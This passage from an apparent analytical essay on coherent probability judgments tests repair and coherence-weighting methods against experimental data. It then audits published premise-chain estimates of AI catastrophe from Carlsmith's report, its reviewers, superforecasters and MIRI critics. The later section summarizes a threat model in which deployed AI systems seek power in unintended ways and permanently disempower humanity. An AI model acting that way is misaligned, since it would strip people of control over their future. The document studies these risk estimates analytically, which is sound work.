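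The external approach also has a difficulty, which Simon French raised with Lindley and colleagues. The analyst's view of the judge may depend on the analyst's view of the event. If the analyst and the judge have usually agreed in the past, the analyst will expect the judge to give a probability close to the analyst's own, so hearing it will provide little new evidence. Lindley and colleagues suggest that shared information may explain such agreement. For example, if both have read the same weather forecast, the analyst should not count that forecast twice.

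Freeling also objects that the method treats the judge's answers as imprecise but then produces a single figure that looks as exact as the ones it replaced. Freeling would report the whole distribution instead, and says that Lindley later reached the same conclusion. With standard deviations of 6 points for the whole and 3 for each part, the 25.7% for cancellation would have a 95% range of roughly 18% to 34%. That range is wider than the original gap between 20% and 30%, and it covers only random error. If the separate questions had inflated each part by 2 points, correcting for this would move the entire range down by more than 3 points.

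## Whether more consistent probabilities are more accurate

Repairing the judge's answers moves the probability of cancellation from 20% to between 20% and 30%, depending on the method. Researchers have tested whether repaired answers are closer to the truth, using questions about weather, shares, basketball games, an election and general knowledge. The results are easy to misread because three different gains can appear in the same experiment.

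One gain comes from repair, which makes a single person's answers coherent. If the repair minimizes squared distance, the total Brier score is certain to fall, so an experiment can only measure how far it falls.

Averaging several people's answers also guarantees a gain in squared error when they differ. Suppose two judges put the chance that a flight will be cancelled at 10% and 50%, and it departs. Their Brier scores are 0.01 and 0.25, which average 0.13, but the average of their answers, 30%, scores 0.09. If the flight is cancelled, the figures are 0.53 and 0.49. The difference is 0.04 either way because it always equals the variance of the judges' answers. The average answer therefore scores better than the judges do on average, even if none of them knows much, but it may score worse than the best judge.

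The last gain is from weighting, which means giving some people more influence than others. This gain isn't guaranteed, so it's where experiments are most informative.

### Repairing one judge at a time

The simplest tests compare people's original answers with versions adjusted to be coherent. Osherson, Shafir and colleagues (1997), in *Probability bootstrapping*, fitted coherent probabilities to the incoherent judgments of people who knew something about the subject. In both domains tested, the fitted probabilities were closer than the original judgments to how often the events occurred. Osherson, Lane and colleagues (2001), in *Coherent probability from incoherent judgment*, asked college students for the chances of simple and compound weather events. None of the students gave coherent answers. The nearest coherent probabilities were close to the students' answers and reliably more accurate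 on a quadratic score.

These results are in the direction expected from the mathematics. A least-squares repair moves a judge's answers closer to every coherent set of numbers, including the actual outcomes and the frequencies in any one set of records, even if the judge knows nothing about the subject. The size of the gain is therefore more informative than its direction, as is any improvement on a measure that the proof doesn't cover.

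Predd and colleagues report both for five panels. The business students judged stocks, another group of students judged economic indicators, basketball fans judged two Houston Rockets games, and Houston homeowners judged local house prices and pollution. Each person assessed 34 events, of which ten were basic and 24 were compounds such as "both of these will happen" or "at least one of these will happen". The table shows average Brier scores:

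| Panel | Judges | Original answers | Each judge repaired | Plain average of the panel | Coherent aggregate of the panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stocks | 47 | 0.309 | 0.273 | 0.286 | 0.245 |
| Economic indicators | 31 | 0.243 | 0.220 | 0.207 | 0.200 |
| First basketball game | 29 | 0.239 | 0.205 | 0.203 | 0.188 |
| Second basketball game | 36 | 0.228 | 0.207 | 0.196 | 0.191 |
| Houston homeowners | 17 | 0.318 | 0.257 | 0.234 | 0.220 |

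Repairing each judge's probabilities separately lowered the average score by 9% to 19%. But someone who answered 50% to every question would have scored 0.25, which is better than the average scores of the business students and the homeowners both before and after the repair.

The proof does not cover slope, the other measure Predd and colleagues used. Slope is the average probability a judge gave to events that happened minus the average for events that didn't, so a higher slope means the judge was better at telling the two apart. Repair raised the slope on all five panels, for example from 0.064 to 0.109 for the stocks and from 0.129 to 0.210 for the homeowners. This looks like evidence that repair brought out knowledge the judges had expressed badly.

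The improvement in accuracy may partly reflect logic rather than knowledge of the subject. Suppose that the basic events are independent, that each has an even chance, and that half the compounds are "both" and half are "at least one". Someone who knows nothing about basketball or house prices, but does know how probabilities combine, will answer 50% for a basic event, 25% for "both" and 75% for "at least one". These answers can be expected to earn a Brier score of about 0.206 and a slope of about 0.18, which is as good as most of the repaired judges achieved. Because "both" is less likely than "at least one", a repair that pushes those answers apart will improve accuracy on any subject. An analyst who only wants the probability of a basic event, such as a home team's victory, should expect less from a repair than these averages suggest.

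### Repairing a whole panel

The last two columns of the table show separately the gain from averaging people's answers and the further gain from making the panel's answers coherent. Plain averaging lowered the original scores by 7% to 26%. The coherent aggregate, the coherent set of probabilities closest to everyone's answers at once, scored 3% to 14% lower than the plain average.

The coherent aggregate helped most with the stocks, where plain averaging helped least. The likely reason is that few compounds in the stock questionnaire had more than one judge, since its 30 basic events can form 2,610 compounds of the permitted kinds. Plain averaging can't improve an answer that only one person gave, but the coherent aggregate can still correct it using other people's judgments of the basic events in the compound.

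The coherent aggregate did worse on the other measure, with lower slopes than the separately repaired judges on four of the five panels. Averaging tends to pull answers towards the middle, which improves the Brier score when people are overconfident but makes the events harder to tell apart.

A later paper, *Aggregating Probabilistic Forecasts from Incoherent and Abstaining Experts* (2008), also found competitive gains over rival methods on real forecasts.

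The largest test used nearly half a million estimates of events related to the 2008 US presidential election, from about 16,000 judges. Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues (2011), in *Aggregating Large Sets of Probabilistic Forecasts by Weighted Coherent Adjustment*, combined these estimates into one coherent set, giving some judges more weight than others. Collins and colleagues count the study among those that extended coherence weighting to elections, after it had improved sports and economic forecasts. The result is less general than it looks from the number of judges, because all the events concerned one election and state results tend to move together. A method that happened to favour the winning side would have appeared accurate on thousands of questions at once.

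*Improving aggregated forecasts of probability* describes two additions to the method, tested on the election estimates. One lets the analyst hold certain probabilities fixed while adjusting the others to fit them. The other corrects for psychological bias in the judges' estimates.

### How coherence weighting works

Coherence weighting gives more coherent judges more influence on the combined answer. The analyst measures the distance from each judge's answers to the nearest coherent set and turns it into a weight. The version that Wang and colleagues used is

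weight = e^(−β × distance)

A perfectly coherent judge gets a weight of 1 and everyone else gets less. The analyst chooses β, which sets how much incoherence lowers a judge's weight. If β is zero, all judges have equal weight.

The judge in the running example gave cancellation 20% and its parts a total of 30%, which puts the answers 0.05 from the nearest coherent set, where cancellation has a probability of 22.5%. (The distance here is the square root of the summed squares, without the complement.) Suppose the analyst combines this judge with the other judge described at the beginning, who gave cancellation 90% and was perfectly coherent, although the airline cancels only one such flight in five:

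| β | Weight of the incoherent judge | Weight of the coherent judge | Combined probability of cancellation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 56% |
| 1 | 0.95 | 1 | 57% |
| 10 | 0.61 | 1 | 65% |
| 100 | 0.007 | 1 | 90% |

In this case every increase in β makes the answer worse. Coherence weighting works only if coherent judges are usually more accurate.

Researchers have also used other formulas. One gives each judge a weight of one divided by the judge's rank, so the second most coherent judge has half the influence of the first even if they are almost equally coherent. Another scales the weights so that the least coherent judge always gets zero, which means that only one judge counts in a two-person panel. After comparing all three, Collins and colleagues prefer the exponential formula, mainly because an analyst can adjust how strongly it penalizes incoherence.

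### A test on general knowledge

In two experiments from 2013, 58 psychology students rated how likely it was that statements were true. The statements covered 60 topics, with four related statements on each. For one topic, the statements were that Neil Armstrong was the first man on the moon, that Buzz Aldrin was, that one or the other of them was, and that Armstrong was not. In one experiment, the students rated a statement from each of the other topics before they returned to the same one. In the other, they rated all four statements on a topic in a row.

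The original analysis reported improvements of up to 30% over a plain average. That figure combines the gains from repairing each student's answers and from weighting them.

Collins and colleagues reanalysed the data to isolate the gain from weighting. They repaired everyone's answers before comparing weighted averages with unweighted ones, and they measured absolute error instead of squared error. Each factual statement is either true or false, so no student's probability can overshoot the truth. The absolute error of an unweighted average therefore equals the average of the students' absolute errors. Unweighted averaging cannot reduce the average error, so any improvement must come from the weights.

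They drew 1,000 simulated panels of each size, from one student to 100, by picking students at random with repeats allowed. On panels of 100, the rank formula with the most severe penalty reduced the absolute error by 21.4%, the most of any version of the weighting. Panels of about ten students already got most of the benefit.

The gain was larger when the related questions were far apart. In that experiment, weighting improved the result in at least 82% of panels of two and in every simulated panel once they had 11 members. When the students answered related questions in a row, weighting improved the result in as few as 59% of panels of two, and panels needed 27 members before it always helped.

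All of these figures come from weighting each student by the coherence of the answers being combined. Collins and colleagues also tried weighting each student's answers on one topic by that student's coherence on the other 59. This brought small gains when the questions were spaced out, but almost no reliable reduction in error when they were asked in a row. Apparently, coherence on the topic itself, such as the moon landing, is what matters, and a student's coherence on other topics does little to predict it.

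### Two routes from coherence to accuracy

Collins and colleagues explain these results by distinguishing two ways coherence can be associated with accuracy, which they call the causal route and the diagnostic route.

The link between coherence and accuracy can be causal or diagnostic. It is causal when following the rules of probability leads people to the right answer. For example, if a question supplies all the necessary figures, someone who applies Bayes' theorem correctly will be both coherent and accurate. The link is diagnostic when coherence is only a sign of knowledge. Someone who knows that Neil Armstrong was the first person to walk on the moon will give Armstrong a probability of 100%, Buzz Aldrin 0%, and "one or the other" 100%. These answers are coherent because true answers can't contradict one another, even if the person has never heard of the probability axioms.

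The diagnostic route explains why spacing the questions helps. A student who is guessing can make the numbers add up if all the questions come together. After 60 other questions, the same student has forgotten the earlier guess and will probably contradict it, while a student who knows the answer will give it again. Spacing therefore exposes people who were coherent only because they could see their previous answers, without making knowledgeable people less coherent.

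For the causal route, Collins and colleagues used data from four experiments in which 2,858 participants learned about a fictional island with two species of turtle that look alike but differ in how often they carry certain genes. Half the participants were told how common each species was and how common each gene was within it, then worked out how common the gene was overall and how likely a turtle with the gene was to belong to a given species. The other half did the reverse. Weighting judgments by coherence reduced the absolute error by up to 38% compared with weighting them equally.

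Here, a participant's coherence on one set of estimates was also a useful guide to their accuracy on another set. The causal route predicts this, since a person who can use Bayes' theorem on one problem can use it on the next. Factual knowledge may not carry over in the same way, because a person who knows about the moon landing may know nothing about the capital of Australia.

The causal and diagnostic routes call for opposite questionnaires. An analyst who relies on the causal route should make the connections between questions as clear as possible, because helping judges follow the rules should make their answers more accurate. The diagnostic route requires keeping related questions apart so that inconsistencies show. Forecasting involves both routes, since a good forecaster needs facts about the situation and has to combine them properly. One way to use both is to ask the related questions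 far apart first, record how far each judge's answers are from coherence, and then show the judge the conflicts. The weights should come from the first round of answers, because almost everyone will look coherent after the second.

### When weighting costs accuracy

In the turtle experiments, the most severe weighting became less accurate as the panels grew from 25 to 100 people, although more information should not normally make an average worse. It still beat equal weights. Collins and colleagues traced the problem to four participants who had answered 50% to everything. These answers satisfied the rules, so the four received full weight, even though they were wrong by about 25 points on average. Small random panels probably included none of them, but large ones often included at least one, and with β at 100 almost all the weight then went to these participants.

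Confident people who are wrong cause the same problem. Someone who is sure that Aldrin was first will give Aldrin 100%, Armstrong 0% and "one or the other" 100%, and a coherence check cannot distinguish this person from an expert. In the general knowledge experiments, the most severe weights produced the largest average gain but were slightly less likely to produce any gain. These weights often reduced the panel to a few coherent and certain people, who were usually right.

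Measuring coherence on a question and its negation makes false experts more common, because a student with no idea can answer 50% to both and be coherent. In the original analysis of the general knowledge data, weights worked better when the measure of coherence ignored these pairs.

How well coherence weighting works also depends on who is on the panel. Collins and colleagues cite an experiment by Karvetski, Mandel and Irwin (2020) on Bayesian problems, in which coherence weighting performed best when the panel had a small number of mainly coherent judges. The weights are nearly equal when almost everyone is coherent, and when nobody is, the largest weights go to judges who are only slightly less inconsistent than the rest.

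An analyst can remove people who give the same answer to every question, though this won't catch confident mistakes. Asking some questions twice may help more, since a person with real knowledge should give the same answer both times. The safest precaution is probably a moderate β. Collins and colleagues got good results from moderate weights with large panels, and from severe weights with panels of about 10 to 25.

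### All three gains in one experiment

All three gains can be compared on the same answers in the experiment on intelligence analysts and Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH) described earlier. Fifty British analysts read about a detained man who belonged to one of four fictional tribes. They learned each tribe's share of the population, how common 12 traits were in each tribe, and which of the traits the man had. If the traits are independent within each tribe, Bayes' theorem gives probabilities of 8%, 15%, 46% and 31% for the four tribes.

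The analysts' four probabilities totalled 177% on average if they had used ACH and 154% if they hadn't. The researchers then processed the answers in stages:

| Answers | Average absolute error |
|---|---|
| Analysts' original answers | 23 points |
| Each analyst repaired by squared distance | 15 points |
| Equal-weight average of all 50 repaired analysts | 9 points |
| Random numbers | 33 points |
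| Random numbers, repaired | 21 points |

Making the analysts' probabilities coherent reduced their error by 35%, and averaging brought the total reduction to 61%. Weighting the average by coherence was slightly less accurate than using equal weights.

Repair improved the random numbers by about 36%, the same proportion as the analysts' answers, so a large gain from repair doesn't show that the judges knew anything. Averaging also reduced the error in the random numbers by a similar amount. As more random sets are averaged, the result approaches 25% for each tribe, which would be wrong by 13.5 points. The typical analyst's error was larger than that, even after repair.

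Someone who ignored all 12 traits and copied the tribes' shares of the population from the question (5%, 20%, 30% and 45%) would have done better still, with an average error of 9.5 points. The estimates of fifty trained analysts, once made coherent and averaged, were only marginally closer to the right answer than those shares.

However, averaging did bring out some knowledge. The averages of larger groups came closer to the correct ranking of the tribes, while averaging more random answers brought no such improvement. To tell whether a method extracts real information, an analyst should therefore check the ranking as well as the size of the errors.

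Normalization would have had a slightly smaller error than the least-squares repair in this experiment, 13 points instead of 15. The experiment had only one set of right answers, so this difference can't establish which method is better in general.

Both problems gave participants all the information they needed, so weighting probably succeeded with the turtles and failed here because coherence was measured differently. The turtle problem required reasoning with Bayes' theorem, and the measure tested whether participants' answers were consistent with each other under that theorem. With the tribes, the measure tested only whether the four probabilities added up to 100%, which anyone can manage without looking at the traits. A coherence check is a better guide to accuracy when passing it requires the same reasoning as getting the answer right.

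### Asking for ratios

In all the tests so far, judges stated probabilities directly. In another method, judges say how many times as likely one event is as another, and the analyst calculates the probabilities from their answers. If a judge says that departure is four times as likely as cancellation, the calculated probability of cancellation is 20%.

Ratio judgments can also conflict. If weather is 1.2 times as likely as a technical fault to cancel the flight, and a technical fault is 1.25 times as likely as any other reason, then weather must be 1.5 times as likely as any other reason. A judge who says "twice" has given incoherent answers, even though the analyst can still turn them into probabilities that add up to 100%.

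*Improving Accuracy by Coherence Weighting of Direct and Ratio Probability Judgments* (2019) reports an experiment that applied repair and weighting to both direct and ratio judgments. Participants judged future events and events with known distributions. Making their answers coherent improved accuracy in every case. More coherent judges tended to be more accurate, so giving their answers more weight could also help, but how much depended on the kind of question and the weighting formula.

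Coherence weighting worked better on the questions used to set the weights than on unrelated ones. Collins and colleagues likewise found that coherence on one topic is a weak guide to accuracy on another. So an analyst shouldn't weight experts' forecasts of wars by their results on a short coherence quiz about flights.

Participants were about as overconfident with ratios as with direct probabilities. Earlier work had found advantages to ratio questions, and they may be easier for some judges, but they don't seem to reduce overconfidence.

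### Whether good forecasters are coherent

Another approach is to test whether the best forecasters are also the most coherent. Some early studies by Wright and colleagues found no consistent correlation, but Collins and colleagues point out that these studies were too small to detect one reliably. The studies also let errors in opposite directions cancel when measuring coherence, but not when measuring accuracy. A judge whose totals were 20 points too high on one question and 20 too low on the next would have looked perfectly coherent.

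Later comparisons give more support to a link between coherence and accuracy. Superforecasters, who ranked in the top 2% for accuracy in a large geopolitical tournament, took a series of laboratory tests alongside less accurate forecasters and undergraduates. They tied with or beat the other groups on consistency, discrimination between different cases, and coherence. The ties mean that coherence does not reliably distinguish elite forecasters on every test. General ability could also explain part of the difference.

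If coherence is a stable skill, a questionnaire could identify good forecasters before any of their forecasts come due. *Measuring probabilistic coherence to identify superior forecasters* (Ho, Budescu and Himmelstein, 2025) develops and validates such a questionnaire, the Coherence Forecasting Scale. Ho (2020) had earlier used scores on the scale to weight people's forecasts on the public platform Good Judgment Open, and concluded that the weights made the combined forecasts more accurate. The correlation between score and accuracy was also high compared with earlier estimates.

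This somewhat conflicts with the weak results for coherence on unrelated topics, possibly because a purpose-built scale measures the general skill more precisely than 59 trivia questions do. Forecasting may also depend more on that skill than trivia does.

Coherence is still a second-best guide. According to Himmelstein, Budescu and Ho (2021), in *Proxy Scores as a Real Time Forecaster Evaluation Tool*, coherence predicts accuracy, as do general intelligence and a habit of revising beliefs in small steps, but past accuracy consistently predicts it better than any other factor. An analyst with a record of resolved forecasts should therefore use that record first. (AI forecasters show a similar pattern to people: FutureSearch found a rank correlation of 0.85 between consistency and accuracy among nine agents.)

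### Rare and distant events

Every test described here used questions whose answers the researchers knew or would soon learn, and most of the probabilities were well above zero. The three gains apply to different degrees for an event that has never happened and might not happen for decades.

The gain from repair is still certain, but it can be too small to matter. Suppose a judge gives a rare event 1% and its three parts a total of 1.5%. The parts add up to 50% more than the whole, as in the running example, but every number is one-twentieth as large. The guaranteed fall in the total Brier score is then 400 times smaller, about 0.000006 instead of 0.0025.

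Such a gain in accuracy is hard to confirm from outcomes. Among 500 independent events with a probability of 1%, about five should happen, while at 0.1% there would probably be one or none. An analyst would need hundreds of comparable events to tell these probabilities apart, and there aren't that many for the catastrophes people most want to forecast.

Making probabilities consistent can make them more accurate in some cases. If someone's intuitive estimate for a chain of premises is well above the product of the probabilities they gave the individual steps, applying the product rule corrects a real mistake. But the result can be no more accurate than those probabilities. A judge who gives each of three premises 50% when the evidence supports only 30% will coherently arrive at 12.5% for the chain instead of 2.7%.

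The diagnostic route is harder to defend. It works because some people already know the answer and the others reveal through incoherent probabilities that they don't. Nobody knows the answer for a distant event, so the most coherent people may just be the most careful with numbers or the most committed to a single theory. Tetlock's committed theorists, who dismissed odd scenarios and so avoided raising their probabilities, would score well on a coherence test whether or not their theory was right.

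One tournament on catastrophic risks allows an indirect comparison. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 people, including superforecasters and experts in subjects such as pandemics and nuclear war. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored them on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025 and found that the superforecasters and experts did about equally well overall. The laboratory tests suggest that the superforecasters may have been more coherent, but if so, this didn't make them more accurate than people who knew the subject. The report covers only near-term questions, so it doesn't show which group is better on distant ones.

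Coherence weighting also has a bias of its own when probabilities are small. Take the judge in the running example and the judge who gave a rare event 1% and its parts 1.5%, and suppose that they had been judging the same event. Each has parts that add up to one and a half times the whole, so neither seems more careless than the other. But the distances are 0.05 and 0.0025, simply because one judge uses smaller numbers:

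| β | Weight of the judge who said 20% | Weight of the judge who said 1% | Combined probability after repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 11.8% |
| 10 | 0.61 | 0.98 | 9.3% |
| 100 | 0.007 | 0.78 | 1.3% |

With severe weights, the panel's answer falls by a factor of nine only because low probabilities leave less room for large gaps. The weighting in effect favors the optimist. A distance based on ratios would treat the two judges alike. Without such a measure, or without evidence that more coherent judges are more accurate on the subject, an analyst would do better to repair each judge's answers and weight all the judges equally.

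## Checking published estimates of AI catastrophe

Some writers have published premise chains for an AI catastrophe, with a probability for each step. The most discussed chain is in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021), a report for the funder Open Philanthropy. Twelve reviewers and 21 superforecasters later answered most of the same questions, giving more than thirty sets of estimates to check. The estimates date from 2021 to 2023, and AI has changed so much since then that they are now better evidence of how people judge a long chain than of the size of the risk.

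### The six premises

The chain concerns what Carlsmith calls APS systems. These are AI systems that make and carry out plans, understand how gaining power over people would affect those plans, and outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as research or persuasion. Each probability is conditional on all the earlier premises being true.

| Premise (by 2070) | Probability | Product so far |
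|---|---|---|
| Building APS systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
| Some deployed systems seek power in ways that cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
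| This power-seeking permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe, meaning a drastic loss of humanity's long-term potential | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounds the result to 5% and would add a percentage point or two for catastrophes that don't fit all six premises. For example, someone might build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, without any strong incentive.

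He also reports that the number is unstable. The product is about 1% with low guesses for the premises and about 40% with high ones, and his central estimate varies between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations he has in mind. These ranges are far larger than a conflict of half a percentage point between two versions of the argument.

In May 2022 Carlsmith raised the overall estimate to more than 10%. The note announcing this gives no new probabilities for the premises, so readers cannot check the new estimate against them. If the fifth premise's probability were the only one to change, it would have to rise from 40% to at least 78%.

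### The same argument in three premises

An appendix to the report restates the argument in other forms. In the shortest, the first premise stays at 65%, the probability that safe systems are difficult to build is 35%, and the probability that unsafe ones then cause an existential catastrophe is 20%. The product is 4.55%.

The estimate for the short version is slightly too low. Its three premises are true whenever all six premises are true, but they can also be true without strong incentives, so the short version's probability should be at least 5.1%.

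The short version's last step is too low to be consistent with the long version. Once APS systems are feasible, the long version gives a 32% chance (0.8 × 0.4) that there are strong incentives and that safe systems are much harder to build. It then gives a 24.7% chance (0.65 × 0.4 × 0.95) that a catastrophe follows, for a combined probability of 7.9%. The short version puts the total probability of the difficulty at 35%, so its last step should be at least 7.9/35, or 22.6%, instead of 20%. All the answers are multiples of five, and rounding could easily produce a gap this small.

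The 35% fits the long version well. It implies a 15% chance that safe systems are much harder to build if the incentives are weak, compared with 40% if they are strong. Carlsmith likewise explains the lower number by saying that, without strong incentives, fewer unsafe systems would look attractive enough to deploy.

The appendix also restates each premise as a way things might go well. The first becomes a 35% chance that nobody can build APS systems by 2070, the next a 20% chance that incentives are weak if somebody can, and so on. This was meant to counter the feeling that a low probability is always the more sceptical answer. But every number is exactly 100% minus the original, so the chance of avoiding catastrophe is automatically 95%. The rewording would have tested the original estimates only if the new probabilities had been estimated afresh.

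Carlsmith says he tried to make the probabilities consistent across all versions. He doubts that the reformulations do much to remove bias, partly because he was used to thinking in terms of six premises, but he found the cross-checking "at least somewhat helpful".

### What the other answers multiply to

The twelve reviewers included philosophers, AI researchers and forecasters. Carlsmith published their answers with *Reviews of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. The 21 superforecasters worked for Good Judgment, a forecasting company, which classed ten of them as AI experts. *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (Carlsmith, 2023) summarizes their forecasts.

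Of these 33 people, 27 gave a probability for every premise and for the overall risk. In 21 cases, the overall figure is the product of the six premises, apart from rounding or a small adjustment. Neel Nanda's premises multiply to 9.0%, and the stated figure is 9%. David Thorstad's multiply to 0.000022%, and the stated figure is 0.00002%. Hardly anyone has an intuition about a risk of one in five million, so most of these figures must have come from multiplication. A figure calculated from the premises will always pass the check, so the 21 matches are not evidence of coherent judgment.

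The other six are more interesting:

| Judge | Product of the six premises | Stated overall probability | Stated figure divided by product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | 44% | 65% | 1.5 |
| AI Expert 4 | 0.007% | 5% | 700 |
| AI Expert 9 | 0.4% | 15% | 37 |
| AI Expert 10 | 0.005% | 0.1% | 20 |
| Non-expert 1 | 2.8% | 5% | 1.8 |
| Non-expert 6 | 16% | 12% | 0.75 |

A stated figure can be higher than the product and still be coherent if it includes catastrophes that the premises leave out. It can't coherently be lower, because a future in which all six premises are true already contains an existential catastrophe. Only Non-expert 6 gives a lower figure. The conflict is small, and lowering the answer on disempowerment from 20% to 15% would remove it.

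Kokotajlo gives APS systems a 77% chance of being feasible by 2070. The six premises account for 44 points of that, which leaves about 33 points for futures in which the systems are feasible but a later premise fails. To reach 65% overall, almost two-thirds of those futures would have to end in catastrophe anyway. That seems high, since in some of them building safe systems turns out not to be especially hard.

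Kokotajlo gives a different explanation for why his overall estimate is more pessimistic than the product of his answers on the premises. He says that multiplying many stages tends to produce estimates that are too low. If so, his answers on the premises need to go up, because they currently conflict with his overall estimate.

The survey's wording adds to the uncertainty. Reviewers had to estimate the probability of an existential catastrophe from scenarios in which all six premises are true. Read literally, that probability must equal the product. But the published table of reviewers labels the same column as an overall probability of doom by 2070, which is a broader event. Eli Lifland, a forecaster and one of the reviewers, avoided the problem by giving separate estimates of 30% for the six-premise scenarios, which is exactly the product, and about 35% to 40% for any existential catastrophe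 involving AI.

### Conditional answers that may not be conditional

Extra scenarios can hardly explain a ratio of 700. AI Expert 4 gave probabilities of 7%, 5% and 6% for the last three premises, and 5% overall. These look like four estimates of how likely each event is to happen at all. Read that way, they are close to coherent, with a 7% chance of a very damaging failure and a 5% or 6% chance that such a failure happens and leads to disempowerment and catastrophe. The product is tiny only if the figures for the premises are treated as conditional probabilities, which the questions were meant to elicit.

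AI Expert 9 may have made a similar mistake. Their overall figure of 15% matches their answer for disempowerment, which was supposed to assume that a trillion-dollar failure had already happened. Non-expert 10, who isn't in the table, described the overall probability as "20% or around 0%". Their probabilities for the premises multiply to 0.0002%, and 20% was their answer to the last premise alone.

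The last premise seems to have caused the most confusion. Forecasters had to estimate the probability that the permanent disempowerment of nearly all humans would be an existential catastrophe, assuming that it had happened. Among the 20 superforecasters who gave every premise a number, nine answered 95% or more and seven answered 20% or less. Some of the seven may really think that humanity could flourish under AI systems it can't control, and Carlsmith regards the question as largely philosophical. Others may have estimated how likely a catastrophe was without assuming disempowerment.

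The difference has a large effect on the result. AI Expert 7's answer of 20% on the last premise gives a product of 0.8% across all the premises, but an answer of 95% would give 3.8%.

Other terms were unclear too. AI Expert 10 gave two forecasts for every question, one for each of two definitions of "strategic awareness", and Carlsmith averaged them for publication. The product of averaged forecasts can differ from the average of the two products, but here that can explain only part of the difference. Whatever forecasts produced the published averages, the average of their products could not exceed about 0.03%, well below the stated 0.1%.

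"Strong incentives" is also vague, and people who agreed about the facts but had different sums of money in mind would have given different probabilities. Carlsmith acknowledges that people who disagree about a premise may be interpreting it differently. A product check can't distinguish these misunderstandings from errors of judgment, but an analyst could probably have done so quickly by showing AI Expert 4 the 0.007% figure.

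### Why the medians don't multiply

Reports of the superforecasters' views usually quote the panel's medians, of which there are two sets. The first comes from forecasts that the 21 made alone in September 2022. They could then discuss the questions on a shared platform, where other superforecasters added forecasts. The second set gives the medians of everyone's latest forecasts in May 2023.

| | Working alone | May 2023 |
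|---|---|---|
| APS systems feasible | 67.5% | 80% |
| Strong incentives | 85% | 90% |
| Safe systems much harder to build | 50% | 58% |
| Trillion-dollar failure | 30% | 25% |
| Disempowerment | 13.5% | 5% |
| Existential catastrophe | 76.5% | 40% |
| Product of these medians | 0.9% | 0.2% |
| Median of the stated overall figures | 0.3% | 1% |

The product is three times the stated figure in the first column and a fifth of it in the second. Neither set of medians shows whether superforecasters' direct estimates are above or below what their premises support, because the median forecaster on one premise is usually a different person from the median forecaster on the next. Taken alone, the May 2023 medians would suggest that the direct estimates are far above what the premises support, and the earlier medians would suggest the opposite.

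Two small panels show how medians can mislead in both directions. Each has three coherent judges who assess a chain of two premises.

| | First premise | Second premise | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panel A, judge 1 | 90% | 10% | 9% |
| Panel A, judge 2 | 10% | 90% | 9% |
| Panel A, judge 3 | 80% | 80% | 64% |
| **Panel A, medians** | 80% | 80% | 9% |
| Panel B, judge 1 | 90% | 20% | 18% |
| Panel B, judge 2 | 20% | 90% | 18% |
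| Panel B, judge 3 | 20% | 20% | 4% |
| **Panel B, medians** | 20% | 20% | 18% |

Panel A's medians multiply to 64%, seven times the median for both premises. Panel B's multiply to 4%, less than a quarter of it.

It is safer to multiply each person's answers and then summarize the products. For the 20 superforecasters who gave all six numbers when working alone, the median product is 0.14% and the mean is 1.5%. The mean is ten times higher because two people, AI Expert 3 at 7.8% and Non-expert 6 at 16%, account for 80% of it. The choice between a mean and a median matters more here than any inconsistency in the typical forecaster's answers.

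In *Dissolving AI Risk*, an entry in a contest on AI risk, Froolow combined survey answers to a similar chain of questions and gave the geometric mean, 1.6%, as the best estimate. The ordinary mean of the same distribution is about 9.6%, but Froolow argued that ordinary means are misleading when the uncertainty covers several orders of magnitude.

That distribution also mixed different people's answers to different premises. Multiplying each respondent's own answers instead gives a geometric mean of about 2.3% and an ordinary mean of about 17%. This is probably because people who were pessimistic about one premise tended to be pessimistic about others, and mixing their answers removes this correlation. Similarly, the superforecasters' mean answers to the six premises multiply to 0.9%, while the mean of their individual products is 1.5%.

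Good Judgment also asked about artificial general intelligence (AGI). In May 2023 its medians were 12% for AGI by 2043, 40% by 2070 and 60% by 2100, rising with later deadlines as they should. The panel's 40% for AGI by 2070 and its 80% for APS systems by the same year could both be right, because the definitions differ. The panel gave a 6% chance that, if AGI arrived by 2070, loss of control over it would cause an existential catastrophe by 2200. Multiplying 6% by 40% gives 2.4%, which is compatible with the 1% by 2070 because the 2.4% covers a much longer period (though these are medians too).

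### The dispute over long chains

Some critics think chains like Carlsmith's produce estimates that are too low even when the multiplication is correct. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), calls this the multiple-stage fallacy. As Max Harms, another MIRI researcher, summarizes the charge, people don't revise their views enough when they assume the earlier stages have come true, and they overlook other routes to the same outcome. They also prefer middling probabilities, so a long enough list of stages can make anything look unlikely.

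The failure to revise is easiest to see when events have a common cause. Suppose humanity is equally likely to be careless or careful about AI, and each of three things has a 90% chance of going wrong if humanity is careless and a 10% chance if it is careful. Each then has a 50% chance of going wrong overall, and multiplying these chances gives 12.5%. But if one thing goes wrong, humanity is probably careless, so the second has an 82% chance of going wrong and, if it does, the third has an 89% chance. The correct product is 36.5%, almost three times as high.

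Nate Soares of MIRI applies the charge to Carlsmith in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. He argues that someone who tries to look reasonably uncertain will give each stage about 50%, so n stages will multiply to about 1 in 2ⁿ, which is 12.5% for three stages and about 1.6% for six. Carlsmith's 5% lies between the two, and Soares worries that it mostly reflects the method. He also argues that if the first few stages happen as described, whoever chose them probably understands the situation, so the later stages should get probabilities close to 100%.

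Soares offers his own answers as evidence. His probabilities for the three-premise version were 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to 77%. His quick answers for the six premises were 85%, 100%, 90%, 95%, 95% and 100%, which multiply to 69%. The shorter version can coherently have a higher probability because it describes a broader event. But Soares also gave the premise about strong incentives 100%, which removes the main reason for the two results to differ. He put the difficulty of building safe systems at 95% in the three-premise version and 90% in the six-premise version, though on his view the question was the same. He chose numbers to the nearest five points, so rounding alone could explain the conflict.

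Carlsmith's own estimate fell instead, from 5.1% with six premises to 4.55% with three. That isn't much evidence against the fallacy, since he had tried to make the versions agree.

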